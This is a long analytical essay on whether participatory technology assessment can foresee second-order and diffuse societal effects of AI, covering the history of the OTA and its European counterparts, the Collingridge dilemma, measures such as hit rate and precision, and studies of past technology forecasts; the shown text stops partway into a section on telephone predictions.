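# Can participatory technology assessment anticipate the second-order societal effects of AI?

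## Technology assessment, second-order effects and what it means to anticipate

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, meant to inform decisions about it. Parliaments, governments and research institutes have practised it since around 1970, on subjects as different as microchips, fertility treatment and missile defence. The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) lists three uses for it: telling decision makers about trends in technology, drawing out the hopes and worries of the people concerned, and helping to set research and industrial agendas.

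Experts carry out some technology assessments alone. Other assessments give part of the work to ordinary citizens, or to the people who design and use the technology, in the hope that a wider group will notice consequences that specialists overlook. It is hard to establish whether this happens, because the most important consequences often appear late and indirectly. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question pressing again, since many of its possible harms would be small for each person but affect a very large number of people.

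### The Office of Technology Assessment and its European successors

The practice was first institutionalised in the US Congress. During the 1960s, members complained that they had to vote on large technical programmes with little advice except from the scientists who wanted the money. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". In October of that year, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

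The office answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and committee chairs could ask it for studies. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Many readers found them thorough and balanced. Critics objected that a full study could take 18 months or more, by which time Congress had often made its decision, and that other agencies did the same work. Some Republicans also thought the office biased, especially in its study of President Reagan's planned defence against ballistic missiles. Congress was cutting the size of government in 1995 when it ended the office's funding, and the office closed on 29 September. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since taken on part of the work,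 producing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

In the first of three essays in *The Future of Technology Assessment* (Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon, 2005), Michael Rodemeyer, a former congressional staff member, recalls that the office's founders wanted an early-warning system for legislators. The office largely gave this up after members of Congress objected. Some saw no practical use in long-range studies, and conservatives suspected that forecasts would lead to regulation. In the second essay, Daniel Sarewitz writes that the office instead produced mostly expert surveys of the state of knowledge on current controversies. If an OTA report doesn't mention an effect that came later, we therefore can't conclude that the staff missed it, since they may not have been asked to look for it.

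Sclove (2010) is harsher in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, arguing that the office generally overlooked effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact, made little effort to understand how one technology can set off a chain of further changes, and never learned to gather the informed views of lay people. Former staff reject the last charge, one calling it "outrageous". Both sides have a point, because the office consulted widely among representatives of organised groups, whereas Sclove was concerned with citizens who speak only for themselves. He was also arguing for a remedy he already favoured, having initiated the first US version of a Danish citizen panel in 1997.

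European countries set up their own technology assessment bodies while the American office was still operating. The Netherlands did so after fears that the microchip would cause mass unemployment. A commission under the physicist G.W. Rathenau studied the question and recommended continuous monitoring of what new technologies mean for society. The government founded the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment in 1986 and it was renamed the Rathenau Instituut on 2 June 1994, according to the institute's *How do we determine our research themes?*. The commission had also advised that citizens should take part in thinking about the social consequences of microelectronics, which the institute considers part of the commission's most important advice.

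Denmark set up its Board of Technology in the same year. According to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* (2013), compiled for EPTA, the network of European parliamentary assessment bodies, the board had to spread knowledge about technology, support the work of parliament and build on the "action research" of the 1970s, in which social scientists worked with the people they studied. Parliament gave the board independent status in 1995 and abolished it in 2012. It continued as a private foundation and, according to EPTA, has called itself Democracy X since 2024. In 2010, Sclove counted a dozen parliamentary assessment agencies in Europe.

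### Participatory, constructive and real-time assessment

In participatory technology assessment, lay citizens or affected groups carry out part of the assessment. The best-known format is the Danish consensus conference, in which a lay panel studies a technology, questions experts in public and writes recommendations that its members agree on.

Sclove argues that citizens have a democratic right to a say, are good at articulating moral concerns, and bring knowledge from daily life that experts leave out or undervalue. He adds that a participatory exercise usually takes between two and twelve months, against about two years for a typical OTA report. The argument from daily knowledge bears most directly on foresight, and it can be tested. If it is right, citizen panels should name effects that expert panels miss. The OECD reports criticism that participatory exercises have had little influence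 on decisions, lack support from mainstream science policy and exclude some kinds of knowledge.

Constructive technology assessment is a Dutch approach that feeds assessment back into the design of a technology. It brings developers, users and other interested parties together while the design can still change. *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) describes it as a shift from assessing the impacts of new technologies to broadening the way people design, develop and introduce them.

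Real-time technology assessment is an American approach that runs social research and public deliberation alongside laboratory research from the start. Guston and Sarewitz (2002) proposed it in *Real-time technology assessment*, using nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, as their example. Their assessors would work inside the research programme, often before users had a product to try, and would rely on opinion surveys, historical comparisons and scenarios.

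The three forms overlap. A consensus conference is participatory by definition, but the encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment* counts it as constructive only when the organisers aim to influence design. In *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, Schot (2001) distinguishes the forms by timing. Expert and participatory assessments, he argues, both judge options that engineers have already designed, and both are meant to shape public policy more than the technology itself. Constructive assessment starts earlier because, according to the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easy to change only while its effects are still unknown.

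### First-order effects, second-order effects and diffuse harms

A first-order effect is a direct result of using a technology for its purpose. A second-order effect arises indirectly, when people and institutions adapt to the first-order effects.

The car's first-order effect is faster travel. A driver covers in twenty minutes a distance that used to take an hour or more. Once many households can do that, some move to cheaper land further out. Builders put up suburbs for them, shops follow with large car parks, and the bus loses the passengers whose fares kept it running. Nobody bought a car to bring this about. Second-order effects can also reach people who never drive. *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, from Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of people being put off cycling by the danger from cars.

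AI writing assistants affect society in a similar way. The first-order effect is faster writing. An applicant who once spent an evening on one covering letter can now send twenty good ones in a morning. Employers then receive more letters but learn less from each, because they can no longer judge much about an applicant from fluent prose. They may turn to timed tests, more interviews, or candidates recommended by people they know, and this last response would shut out people without connections. Schools that judged pupils by essays written at home have the same difficulty. They can switch to supervised exams, which changes what pupils practise.

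The distinction dates from the beginning of the field. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who introduced the first bill for a technology assessment body in 1967 and later became the first director of the OTA, separated "direct" from "derivative" effects. He wrote in 1967 that the further ahead one looks, the less any derivative effect can be attributed to a single new technology, because many other causes contribute to it. He therefore wanted assessors to concentrate on short-term impacts that natural science could measure, rather than on changes in values and attitudes.

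Others disagreed. The National Academy of Public Administration, an advisory body, complained in 1970 that most assessments examined second-order consequences only in technical and economic terms. A survey for the National Science Foundation defined technology assessment entirely as identifying "secondary effects", a definition that a lawyers' meeting took up in 1975. The Congressional Research Service reproduces all of these views without choosing between them. Some of the neglect that Sclove criticizes at the OTA follows from a priority that its first director stated openly and gave a reason for.

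A diffuse harm falls on many people, is small in each case and is hard to trace to one cause, product or event. "Diffuse" describes how a harm is distributed and "second-order" describes how it comes about, so a harm can be one without being the other. Car exhaust damages health with no social adaptation in between, so the harm is diffuse but not second-order. If a town's only railway line closes because commuters have switched to cars, the harm is second-order but concentrated, and residents know what they lost and when.

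Harms that are both second-order and diffuse are the hardest to assess. If writing assistants led employers to rely on personal contacts, each applicant without contacts might lose two or three interviews a year, and none of them could prove it. There would be no accident to report and no single company to sue. Even afterwards, a researcher could detect the change only by comparing hiring figures across thousands of applicants.

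### Four meanings of "anticipate"

People who say that an assessment anticipated an effect can mean any of four things, and the evidence they need is different for each.

People who say that an assessment anticipated an effect may mean that the assessors predicted it, ideally with a probability and a date. Checking a prediction takes a record from before the event and wording clear enough for an outsider to judge. Telling skill from luck takes a fair number of predictions. If assessors gave each of 30 effects a 70% chance, about 21 should have happened. Their record also has to be compared with that of somebody who merely assumes that present trends will continue, since that person gets many things right as well.

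A less demanding form of anticipation is to name an effect as possible. The assessors list "employers will stop trusting covering letters" without attaching a probability. To judge how well they did, a reviewer needs the dated list and a second list of effects that did occur, compiled by people who have not seen the first. The reviewer also needs to know what experts and journalists were writing at the time, because a citizen panel that named an effect after newspapers had widely discussed it added no foresight, though it may have added legitimacy.

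Early noticing means that assessors detect an effect that has already begun somewhere before most other people do, which is roughly what the founders of the OTA hoped for from an early-warning system. Reviewers can measure it by the time between the first warning and general recognition, but that lead time is useful only if it gave somebody long enough to act. They also have to count false alarms, because an office that warns of every possible effect will be early on the real ones too.

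The remaining sense of "anticipate" is to prepare or to steer, so that an effect does less damage or never occurs. Guston and Sarewitz give the example of hurricanes, which nobody can predict individually far in advance, though building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans can greatly reduce the harm. Good evidence for this kind of success is scarce, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the assessment. Sarewitz's essay in the 2005 collection opens with an ironic letter thanking everyone alive for taking part in the experiment of technological change, which has no control case and cannot be repeated. Other evidence can partly substitute for a control case. Developers can testify that a workshop led them to alter a design, and documents may confirm it. Sometimes a city or country that held an assessment can also be compared with a similar one that did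 not.

An assessment can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. A panel may identify an effect that nobody then monitors over the following ten years. Engineers may keep a design easy to change, which limits the damage from an effect no panel foresaw.

Advocates of the newer methods mostly claim to prepare and steer rather than predict. Schot holds that expert assessment predicted social responses poorly, and that constructive assessment does not assume all social effects are predictable. The OECD likewise considers it extremely difficult or even impossible to predict a technology's path, and recommends exploring possible paths instead. James Wilsdon, in the volume by Rodemeyer and colleagues, writes that people who look to early public engagement for better predictions of risk "are missing the point".

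A poor record of prediction therefore does not refute these approaches on their own terms, but they still have to identify possible effects. Kuhlmann, in *Constructive Technology Assessment*, quotes Schot and Rip's statement of the general aim of technology assessment, which is to reduce "the human costs of trial and error learning" by anticipating potential impacts and feeding the insights back into decisions. An impact can inform those decisions only if someone has identified it. A series of workshops that never touched on the effects that later mattered might still have made the design process fairer or the design more flexible, but it would be hard to credit the workshops with foreseeing those effects.

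### Hit rate and precision

Naming is also the easiest of the four to measure, provided that a dated list of the named effects survives. The two main measures are the hit rate and precision. The hit rate, or sensitivity, is the share of actual effects that the assessors had named beforehand. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of the effects they named that occurred.

Hit rate = effects named that occurred ÷ all effects that occurred

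Precision = effects named that occurred ÷ all effects named

Suppose a panel names 40 possible effects of a new technology. Fifteen years later, reviewers find that 20 effects have occurred, 10 of which were on the panel's list.

| | Occurred | Did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the panel's list | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Not on the list | 10 | no count possible | |
| Total | 20 | | |

The hit rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Precision is 10 out of 40, or 25%. One cell has to stay empty, because nobody can count the effects that the panel did not name and that did not happen. In an evaluation of a medical test, that cell holds the healthy patients who tested negative, and a doctor uses their number to work out how often the test raises a false alarm in healthy people. Reviewers of an open-ended list of effects cannot calculate an equivalent rate.

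Neither figure means much alone. If the panel adds 60 far-fetched entries and four of them come true, the hit rate rises to 70% (14 of 20) but precision falls to 14% (14 of 100). If it keeps only the five entries it is surest of and four come true, precision is 80% (4 of 5) but the hit rate is 20% (4 of 20). Which list is better depends on its purpose. A ministry with staff to investigate only five risks would want the short list, while a regulator who most fears a harm that no one has mentioned would accept the long one.

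Vague entries avoid this trade-off by raising both figures at once. Suppose four of the panel's 30 failed entries were specific claims about personal data, such as "employers will obtain applicants' early drafts from the company that runs the writing assistant". The panel replaces all four with "privacy problems", which leaves 37 entries. Suppose also that three of the ten effects the panel had missed involved personal data. A lenient reviewer will now count those three as named, which raises the hit rate from 50% to 65% (13 of 20). The new entry also counts as correct, so precision rises from 25% to 30% (11 of 37).

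The panel has scored better by being less specific. A regulator cannot learn from "privacy problems" whose data is at risk, who would misuse it or what rule might prevent that. A list of "privacy problems", "job losses", "inequality", "loss of trust" and "harm to health" would score close to 100% on both measures for almost any major technology of the past century without helping anyone.

Reviewers can guard against this by accepting only entries that specify who is affected, what changes for them, how, and roughly when, so that a stranger could tell if the change had not happened. An example that meets this standard is "Within five years, small employers will drop covering letters and fill more of their posts through personal contacts."

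The list of effects that occurred needs as much care as the panel's own list. The hit rate depends on whether the compiler counts the growth of suburbs as one effect or five. Diffuse harms may be missing from the list because nobody has measured them, in which case correctly predicting one lowers the panel's measured precision. An effective warning can lower it too. If the warning persuades a company to change its design and the harm never occurs, the entry joins the 30 that did not occur and will look like a false alarm until someone asks the company why it changed the design.

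## Why indirect effects are hard to foresee, and the reply that prediction is not needed

An assessment can miss an effect because nobody asked the people who had the relevant knowledge, in which case a wider panel would have helped. It can also miss an effect that depends on choices people will make years later, because the knowledge needed to foresee it does not exist yet and no panel can supply it. Writers on unforeseen consequences have described both problems, but their most serious arguments concern the second.

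### Ignorance, interest and bad timing

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 paper by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, lists five causes of unforeseen consequences. People are ignorant, often for good reason, since anyone who investigated every consequence before acting would never act. They make errors, typically by assuming that whatever worked before will work again. They may want the intended result so badly that they do not look for others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may also feel bound by their values to act in a certain way and so never consider the consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes.

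Participation could help with some of these difficulties. A company about to launch a product has an interest in not looking too far ahead. Lay people do not share that interest, and they may know things the company does not. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that the knowledge people need to act on a moral problem is often so dispersed that no single agent holds it. That is a good argument for bringing people together, provided that the pieces of knowledge already exist.

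The Collingridge dilemma is a reason to doubt that participatory technology assessment can anticipate the indirect effects of AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a harm, people must know that a technology causes or will cause it, and they must be able to change the technology. They can rarely do both at once. His example, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, is the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. By the time everyone could see these effects, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

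Collingridge thought better forecasting could not solve this problem. Forecasters can weigh probabilities when they know the possible outcomes, but early in a technology's life they do not know them, so he described the decision as one made under ignorance.

Several writers have found the same sequence in AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that continuous deployment in critical services makes the dilemma worse, because people may recognise the consequences only after serious harm has occurred.

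Still, the dilemma is less absolute than its usual wording suggests. Croy observes that an electric car in 1990 was also a new technology, yet people could forecast its consequences far better than those of the 1908 car because they had lived with cars for most of a century. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the tension between knowledge and control is more severe for some issues than others. An assessor of AI therefore has to ask how much a particular use resembles something familiar. Automated screening of job applicants follows a long history of tests and credentials, while there is much less precedent for an AI companion that a child talks to every day.

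### Why inventors misjudge their own inventions

The effects of an invention can remain hard to foresee even after it works. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg collected cases in which the people closest to a working invention misjudged what it would do.

Many pioneers of new technologies failed to foresee their later uses. British inventors built the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. It later drove textile mills, railways and ships, and then generated electricity. Guglielmo Marconi expected his radio to carry private messages between two points that no wire could connect, such as a ship and the shore. When someone first proposed broadcasting, a man who later became a leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon. Howard Aiken, a computing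 pioneer at Harvard, said in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if one basic computer design suited both differential equations and department-store bills.

Other effects depended on inventions that were missing or still crude. Lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to telephone communication. In the early 1960s the laser was indeed of little use to a telephone company, because optical fibre was not yet good enough. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, laid in 1988, carried 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 on the best transatlantic cable in 1966.

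Organisations also need time to adapt. Practical dynamos appeared in the early 1880s, but electricity did not raise measured factory productivity much until the 1920s. To gain the full benefit, owners had to redesign their buildings and rearrange their machines, and those with usable older plants had good reason to wait. An assessor who judged electric power by its first twenty years would have missed most of its effects on industrial work.

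Rosenberg concludes that nobody can predict an invention's effects on society or the economy by studying the device alone. He calls his own evidence anecdotal, and a collection of misjudgements can't show how often people judged correctly. Most of his cases also concern uses and markets, with little about harm. They still matter for second-order effects, because an assessor can't trace the social consequences of a use that nobody has thought of. For example, someone who thought of radio as a link between ships had no reason to worry about how broadcast propaganda would affect politics.

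One of Rosenberg's cases offers some encouragement to advocates of participation. David Sarnoff, an immigrant with little schooling, foresaw radio bringing news and music into every home. He understood the listeners better than Marconi did. But it is hard to identify someone like Sarnoff beforehand. In a published comment on Rosenberg's paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr replies that past generations had plenty of imagination, but most of what they imagined was wrong. Around 1950, many people expected space travel to be common by the 1990s, and many feared total control by a central government. Inviting more imaginative people may help an assessment foresee more of the effects that do occur, but it will probably also increase the share of its predictions that are wrong.

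### Effects that technology and society produce together

Guston and Sarewitz deny that a cleverer analyst could work out a technology's effects from the device itself, though Rosenberg's cases might suggest otherwise. They rely on co-production, the idea from the social study of science that people reshape a technology while it is changing how they live. Its consequences therefore do not follow from the fixed properties of a finished product.

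The writing assistants from the previous section could have indirect effects that are hard to foresee. Employers who no longer trust covering letters might buy software that flags machine-written prose. The makers of the assistants might then adjust them to escape detection, and some applicants would start adding small mistakes to look human. A court might rule that the detection software discriminates against people writing in a second language, which would send employers back to interviews. Each step depends on how somebody responded to the one before, so an analyst could not predict these effects from the original assistant's design alone.

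Mokyr extends the argument to institutions, writing that technology, science and institutions each develop unpredictably and each affect the other two. He adds that people who expect to lose from an invention often resist it, with varying success. So even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities would leave its effects on hiring uncertain, because those effects also depend on labour law, trade unions and professional bodies.

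Even with co-production, some outcomes are more likely than others. Mokyr compares technology with biological evolution, where nobody can predict the next species but a biologist can say that a 300-pound insect would not survive. Assessors have similar knowledge about society. If employers learn nothing from letters, they have a limited number of other ways to choose among strangers, and a panel could list most of them without knowing which would prevail. Co-production is therefore a much stronger argument against confident prediction than against naming possible effects.

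### Warnings that defeat themselves

The last cause on Merton's list explains why an effective warning can later look like a false alarm. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer. Socialist agitation helped workers organise and bargain collectively, which slowed the trend Marx had predicted.

In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson pictured a future without birdsong if people went on using pesticides such as DDT. The philosopher Armin Grunwald, in *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, explains that her warning helped prevent this future by leading to an effective ban on DDT. A reviewer who didn't know about the ban would count this useful warning as a failure.

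Anyone whose forecast failed can offer the same excuse. A reviewer should accept it only with evidence that people acted because of the warning, early enough and on a large enough scale to prevent the harm. It also helps to look at places where nobody acted. For DDT, that would mean comparing bird populations in countries that banned it at different times.

The excuse is less convincing for diffuse second-order harms. Governments could ban DDT, but they would have no comparable product to ban if employers drifted towards hiring through personal contacts, so a warning would be less likely to stop the shift.

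Forecasts can also bring about what they describe, so a correct forecast is not always evidence of insight. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain Collingridge's "hedging circle", in which planners expect demand for energy to grow and build extra power stations in case it does. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, and the planners conclude they were right.

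### The reply: monitor and correct

Guston and Sarewitz concede most of this, calling it a central truth that the development and spread of technology are largely unpredictable. But they reject the assumption that good decisions require accurate foreknowledge, since governments and individuals constantly act on matters they can't predict.

Real-time assessment is modeled on making a series of small decisions and checking the result of each. The US Federal Reserve changes interest rates slightly, watches the economy and adjusts again. Ecosystem managers increasingly treat their interventions as experiments that they may have to modify. In the same way, social scientists working alongside a laboratory would track the research and the public's response to it, and researchers could change direction while that was still easy. All the components of real-time assessment, from historical case studies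 to public deliberation, are meant to support this kind of adjustment.

Collingridge had reached a similar position, though people who cite his dilemma often leave it out. He advised decision makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover mistakes quickly and cheaply, and that the resulting harm is small and soon removed. As Genus and Stirling explain, a system of many small units leaves more options open than one that depends on a few very large units and specialised infrastructure. However, it loses economies of scale. Rosenberg also favoured step-by-step decisions and a varied research portfolio, and criticised the US government for concentrating on nuclear power after the war and neglecting the alternatives. His agreement carries some weight because he was mainly worried about wasted money and had no assessment method to promote.

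The reply frees assessors from the impossible task of predicting indirect effects, and it suits many technologies. A hospital can try scheduling software on one ward, count the missed appointments and switch the software off after a month. However, Guston and Sarewitz say that success depends on "significant capabilities in monitoring the system being managed".

### Harm that is slow to show, cheap to ignore and hard to reverse

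Croy argues, against Collingridge, that monitoring costs money and somebody has to decide what to monitor. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, nobody could have estimated the cost of measuring the pollution. The instruments for measuring it did not exist either. A developer also cannot spend the whole budget on detecting errors, and to decide how much to spend, the developer must roughly predict how frequent and how serious the errors will be.

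Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy replies that flexibility is worthwhile only if the mistakes it guards against are bad enough, and how bad they are depends on the surroundings. His objection succeeds, though it calls for only modest foresight. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) presents flexible regulation and early prediction as separate ways out of the Collingridge dilemma. If Croy is right, even flexible regulation requires enough prediction for regulators to know where to look.

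The need for prediction is greatest when harm is slow to appear. The Federal Reserve receives new figures on prices and employment every month, whereas the effect of a technology on friendship or hiring may take years to appear in any statistic. Suppose a product has one million users, the number doubles every year, and its harm takes five years to become measurable. By the time researchers detect the harm, 32 million people use the product. If lawmakers need another two years to agree on a remedy, the product that started small will have 128 million users.

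Public concern will not reliably make up for this lack of foresight. Guston and Sarewitz acknowledge that it usually arises after a technology reaches the market, and that it arose long after for the internal combustion engine. They also accept that assessment at the laboratory stage may be too abstract to attract non-experts.

Diffuse harm is also easy to ignore. If a service costs each of ten million people $20 a year in wasted time, the total is $200 million, but few people will take the time to complain about $20. The company does not bear the loss and has no commercial reason to measure it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) describes a related difficulty with AI that controls robots and other machines. The disruption is less visible than with earlier automation because this AI replaces tasks within jobs rather than whole jobs or stages of production.

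Monitoring can still give wrong results. Genus and Stirling recount Collingridge's example of Kehoe, the foremost expert on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge used the case to show what can happen when a few experts dominate a field. A lay panel might have asked who else had checked the figures, even though it could not have measured the lead.

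The remaining difficulty is that some effects of a technology are much harder to reverse than others. Refiners eventually removed lead from petrol without anyone giving up their car. Nobody can reverse the spread of suburbs as easily, because millions of households have bought homes there. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that AI may produce harms that spread rapidly from one system to another. Early intervention might prevent such a harm but would be based on little information, and by the time more is known, intervention might no longer work.

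The argument that prediction is not needed therefore holds where feedback is quick, the harm is visible and the technology can still change. It is weakest where none of these conditions is met, as with many diffuse second-order harms. Someone has to identify those possible harms before they happen, if only so that measurement can start in time. For example, to show that writing assistants had led employers to hire more through personal contacts, a researcher would need to know how many posts employers filled that way before the assistants arrived. Few organisations will pay to collect such figures unless they already suspect the figures will matter.

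### What pictures of the future are good for

Assessors who have to name possible effects need a way to think about futures they can't predict. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that they should try to imagine a future transformed by new technology. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a power station, and learner drivers expect a child to run after a ball. They are prepared without special knowledge of the future because similar events have happened before.

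Nordmann distinguishes extrapolating from the present world from imagining one that new technology has transformed. Scientists can extrapolate rising sea levels because they are already part of the present world, but a world with mind-reading machines depends on breakthroughs that nobody has made. By the time such machines were in use, people would have changed too and might value privacy differently. He therefore argues that judging that world by today's values is paternalistic and that predicting its problems is incoherent.

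He also thinks that trying to foresee the future does damage. Hydraulic fracturing for gas was an old idea, yet it surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they expected future energy to come from the latest science. Their attention to the future made them miss "what was right before their eyes". Nordmann would rather have people treat visions of technology as proposals and ask whether they want them. His warning matters for AI assessment, because a panel that meets for only one weekend could easily spend it on superintelligent machines and never discuss the software that already sorts job applications.

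Nordmann's distinction works less well for effects that lie between the familiar world and a transformed one. Employers could lose faith in covering letters, for example, without a scientific breakthrough or a new kind of person. In his own climate example, he counts a forecast of sea level for a given year as knowledge about the present world, but says nobody can know whether climate change will be catastrophic by then. A coastal planner needs to think about what happens to the town when the water arrives, which falls between the two. The case of fracking supports looking more widely at existing technologies, which is itself a form of anticipation. Nordmann ends by endorsing vigilance, historical experience and the monitoring of consequences, which puts him closer to Guston and Sarewitz than his criticism suggests. He also reports Guston's reply that an ethicist who hides from the future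 may help to perpetuate present injustices.

Grunwald answers Nordmann differently. He agrees that nobody can study the future itself, only the pictures of it that people hold now, but these pictures have effects whether or not they come true. The engineer Eric Drexler imagined a machine that would build any object atom by atom. Grunwald considers it scientifically impossible, but the idea helped attract public money to nanotechnology. The vision of almost unlimited nuclear energy led to a reactor at Kalkar, Germany, that cost about seven billion marks and never produced electricity.

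Grunwald therefore recommends analysing such pictures of the future. An analyst can ask who made a forecast and why, and which parts rest on established knowledge, estimates, values or supposition. This has the great advantage of relying on evidence available today. For example, a claim that AI tutors will equalise education may rest on solid trials of tutoring and on an unsupported assumption, worth monitoring, that poor and rich pupils will use the tutors equally.

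Grunwald acknowledges that this analysis reveals hardly anything about what will actually happen. It is also limited to visions that someone has already put forward. Companies and their critics describe spectacular benefits and disasters, but there may be no description of a small loss spread over millions of people. In that case, an assessor who studied only the visions in circulation would miss it.

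In *Negotiating Plausibility*, Cynthia Selin proposes plausibility as the standard for imagined futures. She worked on NanoFutures, an Arizona State University project that invited scientists, policy experts and members of the public to discuss imaginary nanotechnology products. She and her colleagues asked whether each product was plausible, not whether it was likely, so that specialists could not dismiss the discussion as fantasy.

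The team wrote short descriptions of imagined products, drawing on scientific papers, popular science and science fiction. Scientists then looked for technical faults, and a search of 4,700 publications showed whether anyone was doing related research. After one session, the team changed a description of a single memory chip in the brain to a network of chips, because nobody knows exactly where the brain stores memories. It dropped a tattoo that wearers could rearrange with magnets because an engineer showed that a magnet would pull the ink out of the skin. The engineer then used the same effect to design a removable tattoo.

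Unlike most speculation, this procedure is open to inspection and can be used to reject bad ideas. Selin acknowledges that discussion of the future has no evidence or proof in the usual sense, that the choice of products steers what people talk about, and that present problems may receive less attention. By describing consumer products, the team also framed the future in terms of markets.

For second-order effects, the main weakness is in the social consequences, which the team deliberately left blank for participants to fill in. The scientists checked the technology, but no engineer could test these consequences with an equation, and a detailed story about them can seem more likely than it is. For example, a story with five steps, each 80% likely once the previous one has happened, has only about a one-in-three chance of coming true, even though every step looks plausible.

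Requiring plausibility can also exclude real surprises, because experts judge it by what they know at the time. Rosenberg reports that in 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found gas turbines impractical for aircraft because it expected them to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed less than half a pound per horsepower.

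## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Rosenberg's collection of misjudgements doesn't show how often forecasters are wrong. Measuring that requires checking a large number of old forecasts, including unremarkable ones, against what happened. A few researchers have done this, but the forecasts they checked came mostly from engineers, journalists and professional futurists rather than citizen panels, so the results mainly show how hard forecasting is for anyone.

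### Machines are easier to foresee than their effects

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions from that period with the outcomes. By 1976, fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Including the unfinished ones was generous, since even the latest predictions were 36 years old.

Some of the predictions Wise studied were about new technology, and others were about its effects. Those about effects were significantly less accurate, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but the gap may still have been small. Wise's "effects" probably include both direct and indirect effects. The indirect ones were probably no easier to predict, since they also depend on how people adapt.

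Forecasters' accuracy was at best weakly related to their general technical knowledge and unrelated to their knowledge of the particular field, so an electrical engineer would have been no better than a chemist at predicting the future of electric power. People who expected things to stay as they were did about as well as people who expected change. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) cites a later study in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate a technology's success.

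This result weakens the objection that lay people know too little to be worth asking. It does not show that citizens will see things experts overlook, as Sclove claims, because a group can match the experts' score while overlooking the same things.

Forecasters have done much better in one field. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities judged the list. They worked independently and rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, which is stricter than a majority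 vote. If five judges gave a forecast 2 and three gave it 3 ("not yet"), the average would be about 2.4 and the forecast would fail.

About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The pass rate was about 80% in computing and communication, and no higher than 50% in any of the other eight fields. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in the cost and capability of computers, which forecasters could extend. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) had described electronics as the one extraordinary sector in the futurology of the 1960s, and warned that it misled people about the pace of change in other sectors.

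The 80% figure gives little reason to expect that AI's social effects can be forecast, because Kahn and Wiener were listing inventions. Their four best-rated entries were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple applications for lasers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. "Pervasive business use of computers" comes closest to a forecast about society, but it leaves out the second-order effects. A trade union reading it in 1967 would not have learned which clerks might lose their jobs, or whether managers would use the machines to watch their staff. Falling prices made it likely that offices would buy computers, but what offices then did with them depended on managers, unions and customers, whose choices could not be predicted from price trends.

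Muehlhauser points out weaknesses in the exercise even as a test of predicting inventions. Nobody had asked other informed people in 1967 what they expected, so it is hard to tell which entries were obvious at the time. The judges disagreed most about vaguely worded entries such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit". Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, about twice as many as did. They would still have been overconfident on a milder reading he considers, that each entry merely had a good chance.

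In 1968, experts made a set of forecasts about the year 2018. The historian Jill Lepore, quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), writes that most of the machines had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". J.R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly foresaw that sending text and pictures and operating computers from a distance would become almost as universal as the telephone, but he admitted that he could not guess what this would do to the world.

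### What people expected of the telephone

Another contributor in 1968 was Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He expected that by 2018 it would be cheaper to store information in a computer than on paper, and he considered what would happen to tax, social security and census records. Pool later studied other people's forecasts, collecting 186 predictions about the telephone spanning 65 years for *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983).

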